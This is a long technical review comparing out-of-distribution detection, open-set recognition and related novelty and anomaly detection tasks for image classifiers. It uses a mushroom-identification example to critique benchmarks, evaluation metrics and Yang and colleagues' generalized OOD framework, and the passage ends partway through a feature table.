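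The two problems differ in the range of tasks they cover, but not for an ordinary image classifier. Yang and colleagues' example is multi-label classification, where one picture can have several correct labels. A photograph of a basket might show a chanterelle and a death cap, so a single decision to accept or reject the picture would be inadequate. Open-set recognition has also spread beyond still images; *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), for example, applies it to actions in video.

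Vaze and colleagues distinguish the two problems differently. They take OOD detection to include every kind of distribution shift, even in low-level features, and open-set recognition to concern only new classes. This difference depends on the broad sense of "out-of-distribution" and disappears under the narrow sense that Yang and colleagues prefer.

### Does a better classifier reject new classes better?

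Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classify their known classes more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained MSP and two versions of ARPL, a leading open-set method, on the standard benchmarks, and the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

That figure pools several datasets, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Digits are easier to classify than TinyImageNet images, and such differences between datasets could produce a correlation even if improving a given classifier did nothing for detection. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by testing many networks on the same classes. The correlation there was 0.88 for new classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

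Vaze and colleagues then trained the classifiers for longer, with more varied image augmentation and label smoothing. Across six benchmarks, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 79.0% to 92.8%. Replacing MSP with the largest logit added another 1.7 points, probably because softmax discards the overall size of the logits, which tends to be smaller for new classes. With similar training, the better of the two ARPL versions came within 0.03 points of the largest logit. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better training. These experiments don't prove that higher accuracy causes better detection, since varied augmentation could improve accuracy and detection separately.

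Their theoretical explanation is weaker because it relies on calibration, which concerns only pictures of known classes. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. They argue that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, and that low confidence can then indicate a new class. But a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on the three mushroom species and still assign a death cap to one of them with 93% confidence.

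#### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark because the older benchmarks are small and leave "class" vague. Three of its parts cover birds, cars and aircraft. In each part, all the classes are variants of one thing, and people have labelled their visual attributes, such as bill shape. The new classes are grouped as easy, medium or hard by how many attributes they share with known ones. The bird part has 100 known species, 32 easy new ones, 34 medium and 34 hard. Vaze and colleagues pretrained the network on pictures of places instead of ImageNet so that it wouldn't see the new birds in advance.

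The fourth part uses 1,000 known ImageNet classes and two sets of 1,000 new ones, chosen by distance in ImageNet's tree of categories. Each new class's distance is the sum of its distances to all 1,000 known classes. This sum is a doubtful guide to difficulty, because a new class very close to one known class and far from the rest would count as easy, although a classifier is most likely to mistake that kind of lookalike for a known class.

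With the largest logit as the score, AUROC on the birds was 88.3% for easy species and 79.3% for the medium and hard ones combined. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.7% and 72.8%. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet and worse on the birds.

#### Later evidence on accuracy

*Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a method that beats Vaze and colleagues' AUROC by 1 to 2 points on this benchmark while keeping accuracy the same on birds, cars and aircraft. Open-set recognition can therefore improve without a more accurate classifier, though the gain here is small.

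*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) tests two networks that recognize individual cows by their muzzles. The more accurate network is also better at rejecting unknown cows, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. But the networks' accuracies are nearly the same (99.5% and 99.9%), while their open-set equal error rates are 2.8% and 1.6%, so accuracy near 100% is too coarse a guide to how well a network rejects unknown classes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown cows wrongly accepted equals the share of known cows wrongly rejected.

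The link may also break when a classifier keeps learning after deployment. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four methods that update a network on the images it receives, including corrupted images and images from new classes. The methods struggled to classify known classes accurately while also rejecting new ones, and they did not fully exclude new-class images from their updates.

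### Methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark

If the two fields study the same problem, a method from one should work in the other. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training, with ARPL+CS from open-set work, and with outlier exposure from OOD work, which teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees images from an extra set. They then evaluated several detection scores on six OOD benchmarks and four open-set ones. The table gives average AUROC in percent for some of the combinations.

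| Training | Score | OOD benchmarks | Open-set benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary | Largest logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| ARPL+CS | Largest logit | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Largest logit | 98.6 | 93.6 |
| Outlier exposure | Largest logit with ReAct | 86.9 | 93.0 |
| Outlier exposure | SEM | 97.2 | 32.6 |

The first four rows rank in the same order on both kinds of benchmark, and Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation overall. The last two rows, ReAct and SEM, are exceptions. ReAct, which cuts off unusually high values inside the network, lowers performance by nearly 12 points on the OOD benchmarks and by less than 1 on the open-set ones. SEM, a score from OOD work, is excellent on the OOD benchmarks but much worse than chance on the three open-set ones where Wang and colleagues could run it. Good results on OOD benchmarks therefore don't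 guarantee that a method can detect new classes from the same dataset.

Even outlier exposure helped less than its averages suggest. With the largest logit as the score, it improved results on all three open-set benchmarks based on CIFAR-10 but lowered AUROC on TinyImageNet from 81.3% to 80.2%. The drop was larger on the bird part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. There, a network with ordinary training reached 88.3% on easy species and 79.3% on hard ones, compared with 79.2% and 73.8% for outlier exposure with pictures of places, and 75.2% and 70.3% with pictures from a large general collection.

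Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training images. These resembled the test images from outside the known classes in the small benchmarks, but mostly did not in the large ones. Outlier exposure worked better when the resemblance was closer. A detector may therefore do well only because it trained on images similar to those in the test, and the open-set custom of avoiding extra data protects against this misleading result.

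They also recommend the largest logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits, as the most reliable at large scale. Their results for new classes hardly support this. With ordinary training, the largest logit averaged 80.74% on the ImageNet and bird parts of the benchmark, the energy score 80.65% and MSP 80.68%. The advantage over MSP came from tests on known classes with a changed appearance.

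Vaze and Han worked on both studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The studies also don't fully agree. Wang and colleagues report that detection gets worse as accuracy rises on large datasets, the reverse of the earlier ImageNet result. The difference may come from the tests, since the earlier study compared network designs on new classes only, while the later one also covers changes in appearance.

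*TriScore* (2026) introduces an OOD detector and also tests it on four open-set splits, where it averages 83.5% AUROC. MSP, the oldest baseline, averages 83.4% on the same splits, so the new detector transfers to open-set recognition but performs about the same as MSP. The paper acknowledges that open-set recognition isn't the main reason to adopt the detector.

### Measuring naming and rejection together

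Both fields require the classifier to name the known classes correctly, but AUROC ignores whether it does. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticizes it for this reason. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* offers an alternative with two quantities for each threshold θ:

- The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known-class pictures for which the correct class has the highest probability and that probability exceeds θ.
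- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of new-class pictures that the classifier assigns to any known class with a probability above θ.

At an FPR of 10%, for example, CCR is the share of known-class pictures the system still names correctly when it accepts one in ten new-class pictures as known. Plotting CCR against FPR for all thresholds gives the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. At the lowest threshold, the system rejects nothing, so CCR equals ordinary accuracy.

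Suppose two apps each receive ten pictures of listed mushrooms and ten of death caps. App A scores every listed mushroom above every death cap but names only six of the ten correctly. App B scores eight listed mushrooms above every death cap and the other two below every death cap. It names those eight correctly.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the listed mushroom scores higher | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
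| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Listed mushrooms accepted when one death cap passes | 10 | 8 |
| Of those, correctly named | 6 | 8 |
| CCR at 10% FPR | 60% | 80% |

AUROC favours app A, although at this threshold app A gives four listed mushrooms the wrong name and app B gives none. (Each app also misnames the one death cap that it accepts.)

Real results show the same gap. In Vaze and colleagues' bird test, the AUROC for easy species is 88.3%, but the area under the OSCR curve is 79.8%. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.7% and 67.0%. The gap is more extreme in an example outside image work. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for the energy score on recordings of brain activity, but at 10% FPR the system accepts and correctly names only 22% of the known seizures, partly because its ordinary accuracy is 55%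 to 74%.

Wang and colleagues propose another joint measure, outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a decision as correct if the system accepts a picture and names it correctly, or rejects a picture that it would have misnamed. This matches the target that Averly and Chao set for detectors. For a network with ordinary training, the average over all thresholds is 0.661 for MSP and 0.658 for the largest logit. This reverses the order of the two scores, but the difference is too small to matter.

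Joint measures have practical limits. A developer needs pictures of new classes to find the threshold for a given FPR, and the result holds only for new classes that are similarly difficult. Most applications need a very low FPR, but *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) reports that some methods give so many pictures of new classes a probability of 1 that no threshold can make the FPR that low. An average can also be high even if the classifier always gets one species wrong. A wrong name and an unnecessary rejection lower CCR equally, although a wrong name is more dangerous for a mushroom picker.

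## How does the generalized out-of-distribution framework join these tasks, and does it hold?

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task under two names. Yang and colleagues go further and place anomaly, novelty and outlier detection in the same family. Their framework, generalized OOD detection, appeared in a 2021 preprint and, with some changes, in a journal in 2024. It starts from what the five tasks share: someone defines an in-distribution, and a detector has to find whatever falls outside it. Four questions then separate the tasks:

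1. Should the detector look for covariate shift or semantic shift?
2. Do the in-distribution data contain one class or several?
3. Must the system tell the known classes apart?
4. Does a training stage come before the test, or does the detector receive all the observations at once?

| Shift to detect | Known classes | Told apart? | Training stage? | Task | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Treated as one | No | Yes | Sensory anomaly detection | Inspecting one product for defects |
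| Semantic | One | No | Yes | Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | Collecting only hot-dog pictures |
| Semantic | Several | No | Yes | Multi-class novelty detection | Setting aside pictures of any unlisted mushroom |
| Semantic | Several | Yes | Yes | Open-set recognition, OOD detection | Identifying mushrooms and refusing the rest |
| Either | Whatever the majority shows | No | No | Outlier detection | Cleaning a scraped dataset |

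Outlier detection means finding the items in a given dataset that differ markedly from the others. The majority serves as the in-distribution because there is no separate set of normal items. Suppose a developer downloads 1,000 pictures for the search term "penny bun", of which 950 show the mushroom, 40 show bread rolls and 10 are almost black. An outlier detector should pick out the rolls because of what they show and the dark pictures because of how they look. But if 600 of the pictures show bread, a detector that works as defined will discard the mushrooms as outliers.

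In Yang and colleagues' hot-dog example, hot dogs are normal, steaks and cats are anomalies, and French and American hot dogs count as one class. The developer assumes that all the pictures will be realistic photographs, so the definition of normal doesn't determine how to treat a drawing of a hot dog.

Collecting hot dogs and cleaning the penny bun download both aim for a pure collection, but they are in different rows of the table because only the hot-dog developer starts with pictures known to be correct. If the other developer picked out 100 good penny buns by hand and trained a detector on them, the cleaning job would become one-class novelty detection. The table is useful here because both developers can use it to find the right literature.

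### Faults that better wording would repair

Yang and colleagues contradict themselves about semantic anomaly detection. They first write that its normal items should belong to only one class, but later, under novelty detection, they divide it into one-class and multi-class forms. Another passage shows they mean that anomaly detection treats the normal items as a whole, however many classes they contain. They could remove the contradiction by writing that the normal items "count as one group" instead of "belong to only one class."

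The repair raises a doubt about separating tasks by the number of known classes. In both one-class and multi-class novelty detection, the correct output is only "accept" or "reject". Yang and colleagues justify the distinction by the methods available, since a developer with several labelled classes can train a classifier on them. That reason depends more on the labels than on the number of classes, so it would be clearer to ask whether the training images have class labels.

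A second contradiction is that Yang and colleagues say only semantic shift occurs in semantic anomaly detection, but also say that a change in the labels changes the inputs. It nearly always does, despite the red and white counterexample. In the journal version, they try to resolve this by defining the shifts by intention. Covariate shift is an intended change to the inputs with no deliberate change to the labels, and semantic shift is a change aimed at the content.

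That test works for someone who builds a benchmark and chooses whether to blur the pictures or swap the species, but not for pictures taken in a wood, where nobody intended a death cap to appear. A better test is whether each picture's label is on the classifier's list of classes, which makes a death cap a case of semantic shift and a chanterelle in snow a case of covariate shift.

Both shifts can realistically occur together, as in a picture of a death cap in snow. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams of pictures in which known and new classes undergo the same change, such as different weather. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that the two shifts can be entangled. The framework can handle such mixtures as long as the developer asks which shift the detector should flag, not which shift occurs. Yang and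 colleagues take essentially the same view, since they want a model that faces both shifts to detect the new classes and stay robust to other changes.

The journal version also introduced a fault by stating that semantic shift may involve new categories "or the alteration of existing ones". Taken literally, this covers taxonomists moving specimens between two listed species, but Yang and colleagues still require that out-of-distribution labels not overlap with the training labels. Deleting the phrase would restore the earlier meaning.

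The question about the training stage covers both whether the developer has training pictures for the task and whether the detector may compare the test pictures with one another. Separating these two questions gives four cases.

| | One test picture at a time | Many test pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | Anomaly, novelty and OOD detection; open-set recognition | Novelty discovery, open-set domain adaptation |
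| No training pictures | Detection with CLIP from class names alone | Outlier detection |

In novelty discovery, the developer has some labelled pictures and looks for new classes in a large unlabelled set, which may consist mostly of those classes. Yang and colleagues treat it as a neighbouring topic outside the five tasks. Open-set domain adaptation also uses unlabelled test data, to adjust to a change in the known classes while finding the new ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner doesn't see the unlabelled test data in open-set recognition, which is one of the five tasks, but *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) describes it as a task in which the learner sees that data and can adapt its score to the new class.

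### Limits that rewording can't remove

In the framework, a scratched bolt is a sensory anomaly because it is still a bolt. But the type of shift depends on how the labels are defined, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses only two labels for anomaly detection, normal and abnormal. Suppose all the training bolts are sound and 1% of the test bolts are scratched. If the labels are kinds of object, every picture in both sets shows a bolt, so P(Y) stays the same and the shift is covariate. If the labels are "normal" and "defective", then P(defective) = 0 in training and P′(defective) = 0.01 at test time, which meets the support condition for semantic shift.

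The bolts and pictures are the same under both answers, so measuring them can't show which is right. Even if developers agree on a convention, such as that labels always name kinds of object, somebody still has to decide whether a bolt without a thread is a defective bolt or a normal rod. The type of shift therefore depends on the label list as well as the pictures. This matters little for the mushroom app, where the list already exists, but more in factory inspection, where the engineer chooses the labels.

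Yang and colleagues call outlier detection an outlier in their framework because it has no separate training and test stages. They include it partly because outliers are intuitively out-of-distribution, and partly to help readers with a confusing set of terms. I would put the difficulty more strongly than they do, because a shift requires two distributions and a single set of images provides only one.

 

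Treating the pile as a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from the majority and a share ε from elsewhere, works for the bread rolls. But among 1,000 cap widths drawn from a single bell curve, about three will lie more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance. An outlier detector may flag those mushrooms although nothing has shifted.

The four questions also omit the purpose of detection. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance for Known and Novel Anomalies* (2026) describes a system that recognizes healthy tissue and several known abnormalities in images, and must also detect unknown ones. By the table, this is OOD detection. Yet the paper counts both known and unknown abnormalities as positive and healthy tissue as negative, because the main aim is to miss no disease, and distinguishing known from unknown abnormalities is secondary.

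In the mushroom app, too, calling a death cap "penny bun" is far more dangerous than calling it "fly agaric", but in the framework both are the same error, a new class that the detector missed.

The framework has no row that combines covariate shift, several classes, and a requirement to classify them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes in appearance make an image unsuitable for the task, so a classifier should reject it even if it shows a known class. Yang and colleagues allow this as an exception within OOD detection, for high-risk uses such as medicine. A row for these cases would be easy to add, but deciding what belongs in it is harder because such changes range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and the 2026 paper concedes that there is no universal definition of the boundary.

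### Joining the fields by their methods

*A Unified Survey*, by Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as the preprint by Yang and colleagues. Yixuan Li co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The two surveys define some terms differently. Salehi and colleagues treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class. They distinguish it from anomaly detection by its clean training data, since the training data in anomaly detection may contain some unnoticed anomalies.

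Their main way of joining the fields, however, is to compare methods. They tabulate 24 of them from novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection, with the score each one uses, and sort them by technique regardless of the field they came from. One example is the use of geometric transformations. In the one-class setting there are no labels, so a classifier could succeed by answering "normal" every time. The developer can create labels by transforming each picture, for instance by rotating it, and training the network to say which transformation it underwent. The score for a new picture x adds up the probabilities of the right answers:

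S(x) = P(T₁ | T₁(x)) + P(T₂ | T₂(x)) + … 

where Tᵢ(x) is the picture after transformation i. If a network trained on penny buns recognizes each of four rotations of a penny bun with probability 0.9, the score is 3.6. If it manages only 0.5 for a death cap, the score is 2.0, and a threshold of 3 separates them. The table in *A Unified Survey* lists this idea under novelty detection in 2018, OOD detection in 2019 and open-set recognition in 2020. Training on extra outliers has a similar history, with different names in different fields, each of which regarded it as new.

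This approach avoids the dispute about the scratched bolt, since the method is the same whichever name the scratch gets. The survey is also the more useful one for someone who has a problem and wants ideas for solving it. But two problems can share a method and still differ. Salehi and colleagues warn that the fields test their methods differently, so a method from OOD detection needs more evaluation before the other fields rely on it. Their warning is justified, since the SEM score did very well on OOD benchmarks but worse than chance on open-set ones.

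### A formal theory of novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, distinguish the state of the world, an agent's observation of it through a camera or other sensor, and the agent's response. The agent may be a robot or just a classifier. Each of the three can be novel independently of the others.

A world state w′ is novel if it differs enough from everything in the agent's experience E:

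min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w in E

D is a task-dependent measure of dissimilarity, and δ is a threshold. For the mushroom app, D could be zero for two pictures of the same species and large for different species, so snow in a picture doesn't count as novelty. Observation novelty is defined the same way, but on sensor data. Agent novelty occurs when the agent itself flags something as new.

| Mushroom case | Name |
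|---|---|
| A death cap looks different from all earlier mushrooms, and the app flags it | Unanimous novelty |
| A death cap's photograph is too similar to earlier ones to count as different | Imperceptible novelty |
| A transmission error garbles a picture of a chanterelle, and the app flags it | Faux novelty |
| The app gives a death cap a listed name | Ignored novelty |

Boult and colleagues then add regret, the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best one. Regret separates harmful mistakes from nearly harmless ones, which the four questions do not. A novelty that causes almost no regret is "managed". A death cap labelled "fly agaric" is ignored but more or less managed, since the picker leaves it in the wood. The same mushroom labelled "penny bun", an edible species, is ignored with high regret.

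Their worked example is CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took agents that were near-optimal in one simulated world and tested them in others. Moderate changes to gravity or to the strength of the push did not affect performance, even though the agents still calculated with the old values, but a steady sideways force made it worse. A change can therefore be real and measurable without requiring a response.

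The theory is this general because it leaves D and δ unspecified, even though they largely determine what counts as novel. Boult and colleagues say that any task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each set of choices, and that in general only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can tell whether something is a world novelty. The theory also leaves the dispute about the bolt unresolved, because people can still disagree about whether D should measure scratches.

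Their notion of experience, E, also differs from a label list because it includes everything the agent has met so far, whether or not the agent learned from it. Once the agent has met one death cap, the next is no longer a world novelty, but a classifier with three labels will still mislabel it. Restricting E to the training data would bring the two definitions closer. The theory is better than the four questions for analysing what went wrong in a given case, but it gives a developer less help in finding the right methods.

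### The second version, after vision-language models

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), who include several of the original authors, revise the framework for models such as CLIP in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. They counted image papers that use vision-language models and were published in leading conferences and journals between 2021 and April 2025.

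| Task | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | 26 |
| Sensory anomaly detection | 21 |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection | 3 |
| Open-set recognition | 1 |
| Outlier detection | 1 |

Two of the three papers on semantic anomalies also count as papers on sensory anomalies, because they present general detectors for both kinds of anomaly. Miyai and colleagues conclude that research on semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection has become inactive, and that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection.

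They give a separate reason for each change. One-class semantic anomaly detection already reaches about 99% on the usual datasets, which leaves little to improve. The multi-class form pools the known classes into one, which wastes CLIP's ability to tell named classes apart. Outlier detection lost much of its purpose because CLIP needs few or no training pictures, so there is less scraped data to clean. Researchers now split ImageNet into known and new classes, as in earlier open-set recognition work, but call this "hard OOD detection".

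The evidence for the merger is stronger than the evidence for inactivity. Only one paper was counted under open-set recognition, but this mainly shows that people have changed the name, since the same experiment would count under OOD detection. The count is also too limited to show that a task is inactive, because it leaves out video, smaller venues and every paper that doesn't use a vision-language model, and it includes no figures from before 2021 for comparison. Miyai and colleagues also say that harder, more fine-grained datasets could revive one-class work, and that a new problem setting from 2024, in which unlabelled training pictures include some from outside the known classes, could do the same for outlier detection.

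OOD detection remains because a model's broad knowledge doesn't include which classes the user cares about. Miyai and colleagues therefore redefine the task as detecting images that belong to none of the classes the user has named. Anomaly detection remains because a scratch on a bolt is a defect no matter how well the model handles scratched bolts. Most of this work also tries to locate the defect on the product, while OOD detection with these models gives one result for the whole image.

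Miyai and colleagues add that the definition of anomaly detection hasn't changed. That seems fair for factory inspection, but less so for video, which they left out. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) concerns detectors that should flag only the events a user has described. If the user asks for fights, the detector should not flag a traffic accident. The user's description is similar to the list of class names a user gives in OOD detection.

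The paper also found that the usual tests can hide a detector's failure to follow the user's definition. These tests count both ordinary footage and unrequested anomalies as negative, so a detector that flags anything unusual can score well. In one system, a branch that never received the definition scored nearly as well as the full model.

### How later papers use the scheme

Some researchers use the framework much as intended. *G-OSR* (2025), a benchmark for graphs (data made of linked items), draws on it to test methods from OOD detection, anomaly detection and open-set recognition on the same open-set task.

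Other papers use the framework's name for a different set of tasks. *Towards Open-World Human Action Segmentation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) lists four sub-tasks of the "generalized OOD framework": OOD detection, open-set recognition, generalized zero-shot learning and open-world recognition. This list omits anomaly, novelty and outlier detection, and it includes zero-shot learning and open-world recognition, which Yang and colleagues treat as related topics outside the framework. The 2025 paper also says that open-set recognition extends OOD detection by classifying the known samples, although both tasks require this in the original framework.

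Many papers adopt only the framework's division into semantic and covariate shift, often defining the two more loosely. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), on recognizing the styles of monuments, describes semantic shift as a change in the label distribution, "for instance" through new categories. That description also covers a change in how common the known classes are, such as more penny buns in a good season. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* draws finer distinctions within each type of shift, because one covariate shift may call for removing noise and another for discarding the picture.

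*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on data such as laser scans, makes the most misleading simplification. It cites Yang and colleagues, then says that semantic shift corresponds to OOD detection and covariate shift to anomaly detection. This is a reasonable shortcut for describing 3D work on factory defects, but as a general account of the tasks it leaves out semantic anomaly detection. The hot-dog collector, who wants to exclude steaks and cats and has no classes to tell apart, would then have to look under OOD detection, where most methods assume a classifier with several labelled classes.

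## When does a class count as new?

A death cap is a new class for an app that sorts mushrooms into chanterelles, fly agarics and penny buns. P(death cap) = 0 in training and P′(death cap) > 0 at test time, so the support condition for semantic shift holds. If the developer relabels the same training pictures as "edible" or "poisonous", the death cap is no longer new, because "poisonous" is the correct label for it. The fly agarics already make P(poisonous) greater than zero in training, so the death cap is an unfamiliar-looking example of a known class, which is covariate shift.

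| Labels on the list | Correct label for a death cap | New class? |
|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle, fly agaric, penny bun | None | Yes |
| Edible, poisonous | Poisonous | No |
| *Cantharellus*, *Amanita*, *Boletus* (the three genera) | *Amanita* | No |
| Mushroom, flower | Mushroom | No |

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls semantic shift "label-altering". Wang and colleagues list beak shape, colour and texture as possible attributes of an image. An unfamiliar beak shape may indicate a new class if the labels are bird species, but it is only a variation in appearance if the label is "bird".

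Changing the labels doesn't make the app safer. The fly agaric was the only poisonous mushroom in training, so the network may have learned that red caps are poisonous and other caps are not. It could then label the pale green death cap "edible", and even a perfect detector of new classes would accept the picture.

### Nested labels and hybrids

To find the new classes, it is better to check whether any label on the app's list is true of the object in the picture than to compare two lists of names, which can miss a match. Suppose a test set labels some pictures "bolete", the group of mushrooms that includes the penny bun. The word "bolete" isn't on the app's list, but some of those pictures show penny buns, and the app is right to say so.

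Large benchmarks often fail this test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found three kinds of fault in the labels. Some labels are nearly identical ("African bush elephant" and "African elephant"), some overlap ("corn" and "food"), and some omit something in the picture, as when a picture labelled "athlete" also shows a T-shirt, which is a known class. Pictures with such labels distort a detector's score, as TinyImageNet's dogs do in tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

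Hybrids raise a different difficulty, because whether they count as new depends on what the labels mean. A classifier with the labels "Labrador" and "poodle" may receive a picture of a labradoodle. If the labels mean purebred dogs, neither is correct and the labradoodle is a new class. If they mean any dog with such ancestry, both are correct, and the classifier needs to be able to give two labels. Softmax might give each breed 50%, but it could do the same for a blurred picture of a purebred poodle, so an even split doesn't show that the dog is a hybrid. Somebody has to define the labels before the detector can be evaluated.

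### Near and far

Researchers often divide new classes into near OOD and far OOD. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call images near OOD if they differ from the training images only in their classes, and far OOD if they also look considerably different. Others use "near" for classes close in meaning to the known ones, as Vaze and colleagues did when they chose new ImageNet classes by their distance from the known classes in a tree of categories. Two of the four pictures below are near OOD under one definition and far OOD under the other.

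| Picture sent to the mushroom app | Close in meaning to the listed species? | Looks like the training photographs? | By Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' definition | By meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap photographed in the wood | Yes | Yes | Near | Near |
| Shoe photographed in the wood | No | Yes | Near | Far |
| Watercolour of a death cap | Yes | No | Far | Near |
| X-ray of a shoe | No | No | Far | Far |

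*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that a detector that responds to the style of a picture instead of the object can do well on far OOD, where the change in appearance is large.

To separate the two influences, Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in several styles. They trained on photographs of half the classes, then tested on photographs of the other half, sketches of the first half, and sketches of the other half. New classes in the familiar style were the hardest to detect, and new classes in the new style were the easiest. This design treats each kind of shift as either present or absent, so it can't measure how far a new class is from the known ones.

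### Measuring meaning and appearance separately

Long and colleagues compare the question of when a picture becomes out-of-distribution to the sorites paradox, the old puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They propose to measure how far each picture is from the known classes instead of arguing over where to draw the line. Their benchmark, Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD), measures distance in meaning and in appearance separately, with the help of CLIP:

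1. Combine class names with styles to produce descriptions such as "a photo of a shoe", "a sketch of a shoe" and "a photo of a corn cob". CLIP turns each description into a list of numbers.
2. Learn a rotation of these lists, which loses no information, so that the first half of each list records meaning and the second half records appearance. Training brings the photo and the sketch of the shoe close together in the first half, and the two photos close together in the second.
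3. Apply the same rotation to images. This works because CLIP gives a picture and a matching description similar lists.
4. For each test image, measure the distance to similar known-class images in each half. (They use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise.)

The known classes are the 1,000 in ImageNet. The test images come from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. Long and colleagues sort about 11.6 million of them into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift.

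The group sizes show that semantic and covariate distance are closely linked in ordinary collections. Of the images at the lowest semantic level, 91% are at one of the two lowest covariate levels, compared with less than 2% of those at the highest semantic level. Choosing a benchmark's new classes only by their distance in meaning therefore also tends to select pictures that look different. To fill the sparse groups, Long and colleagues generated a second set of images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut, with 5,000 images per group.

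They tested eight detection methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table shows by how many percentage points the AUROC of five of them changes with each additional level of shift. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images, and RankFeat removes the strongest pattern from the network's features before computing a score.

| Method | Real images, per semantic level | Real images, per covariate level | Generated images, per semantic level | Generated images, per covariate level |
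|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

On real images, the AUROC of MSP rises by about 39 points over the seven steps from the lowest semantic level to the highest. Changes in appearance have a smaller effect and usually make new classes harder to detect. On generated images, several methods do better with more extreme styles. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes obscure the object, while a drastic style such as papercut looks foreign regardless of the object. They conclude that GradNorm relies less on meaning than other methods do. The results on real images fit this conclusion, but on generated images GradNorm gains more per semantic level than MSP does.

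The separation isn't perfect, because the half that is supposed to record only appearance still contains some information about the object. Long and colleagues used each half of CLIP's numbers to classify ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was 67.5% with the meaning half, close to the 70.1% achieved with the full list. With the appearance half it was 7.3%, which they call extremely low, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

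They also report that the AUROC of MSP rises from 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K to 79.5% on images with larger semantic shifts, and attribute this to fewer faulty labels. The rise is probably also due to the remaining classes being further from the known ones and so easier to detect.

The comparison with a heap of sand is also only partly right. Corn and food overlap because of how people wrote the labels, and better labels would remove the overlap. A death cap is close to a fly agaric by any sensible measure of meaning, but a mycologist can still draw an exact line between the two species. IS-OOD helps show how a detector's performance varies with distance, but a developer still needs a label list to decide which pictures the app should reject.

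### A new class that the classifier can't tell apart

A classifier may be unable to detect some new classes because of the features it learned. Training pushes a network to use features that separate the known classes, but not to use any others. If a new class differs only in those other features, the classifier's output won't show that it is new. *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea in a definition and a theorem.

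They represent each class i by the average μᵢ of its feature vectors. The semantic space contains every direction that one can build from the differences between known classes:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

The remaining directions form the covariate space. All known classes have the same average there, so it doesn't help to separate them.

Suppose a picture has three features, and the averages are as follows.

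| | Redness | Funnel shape | Greenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fly agaric | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penny bun | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Death cap (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

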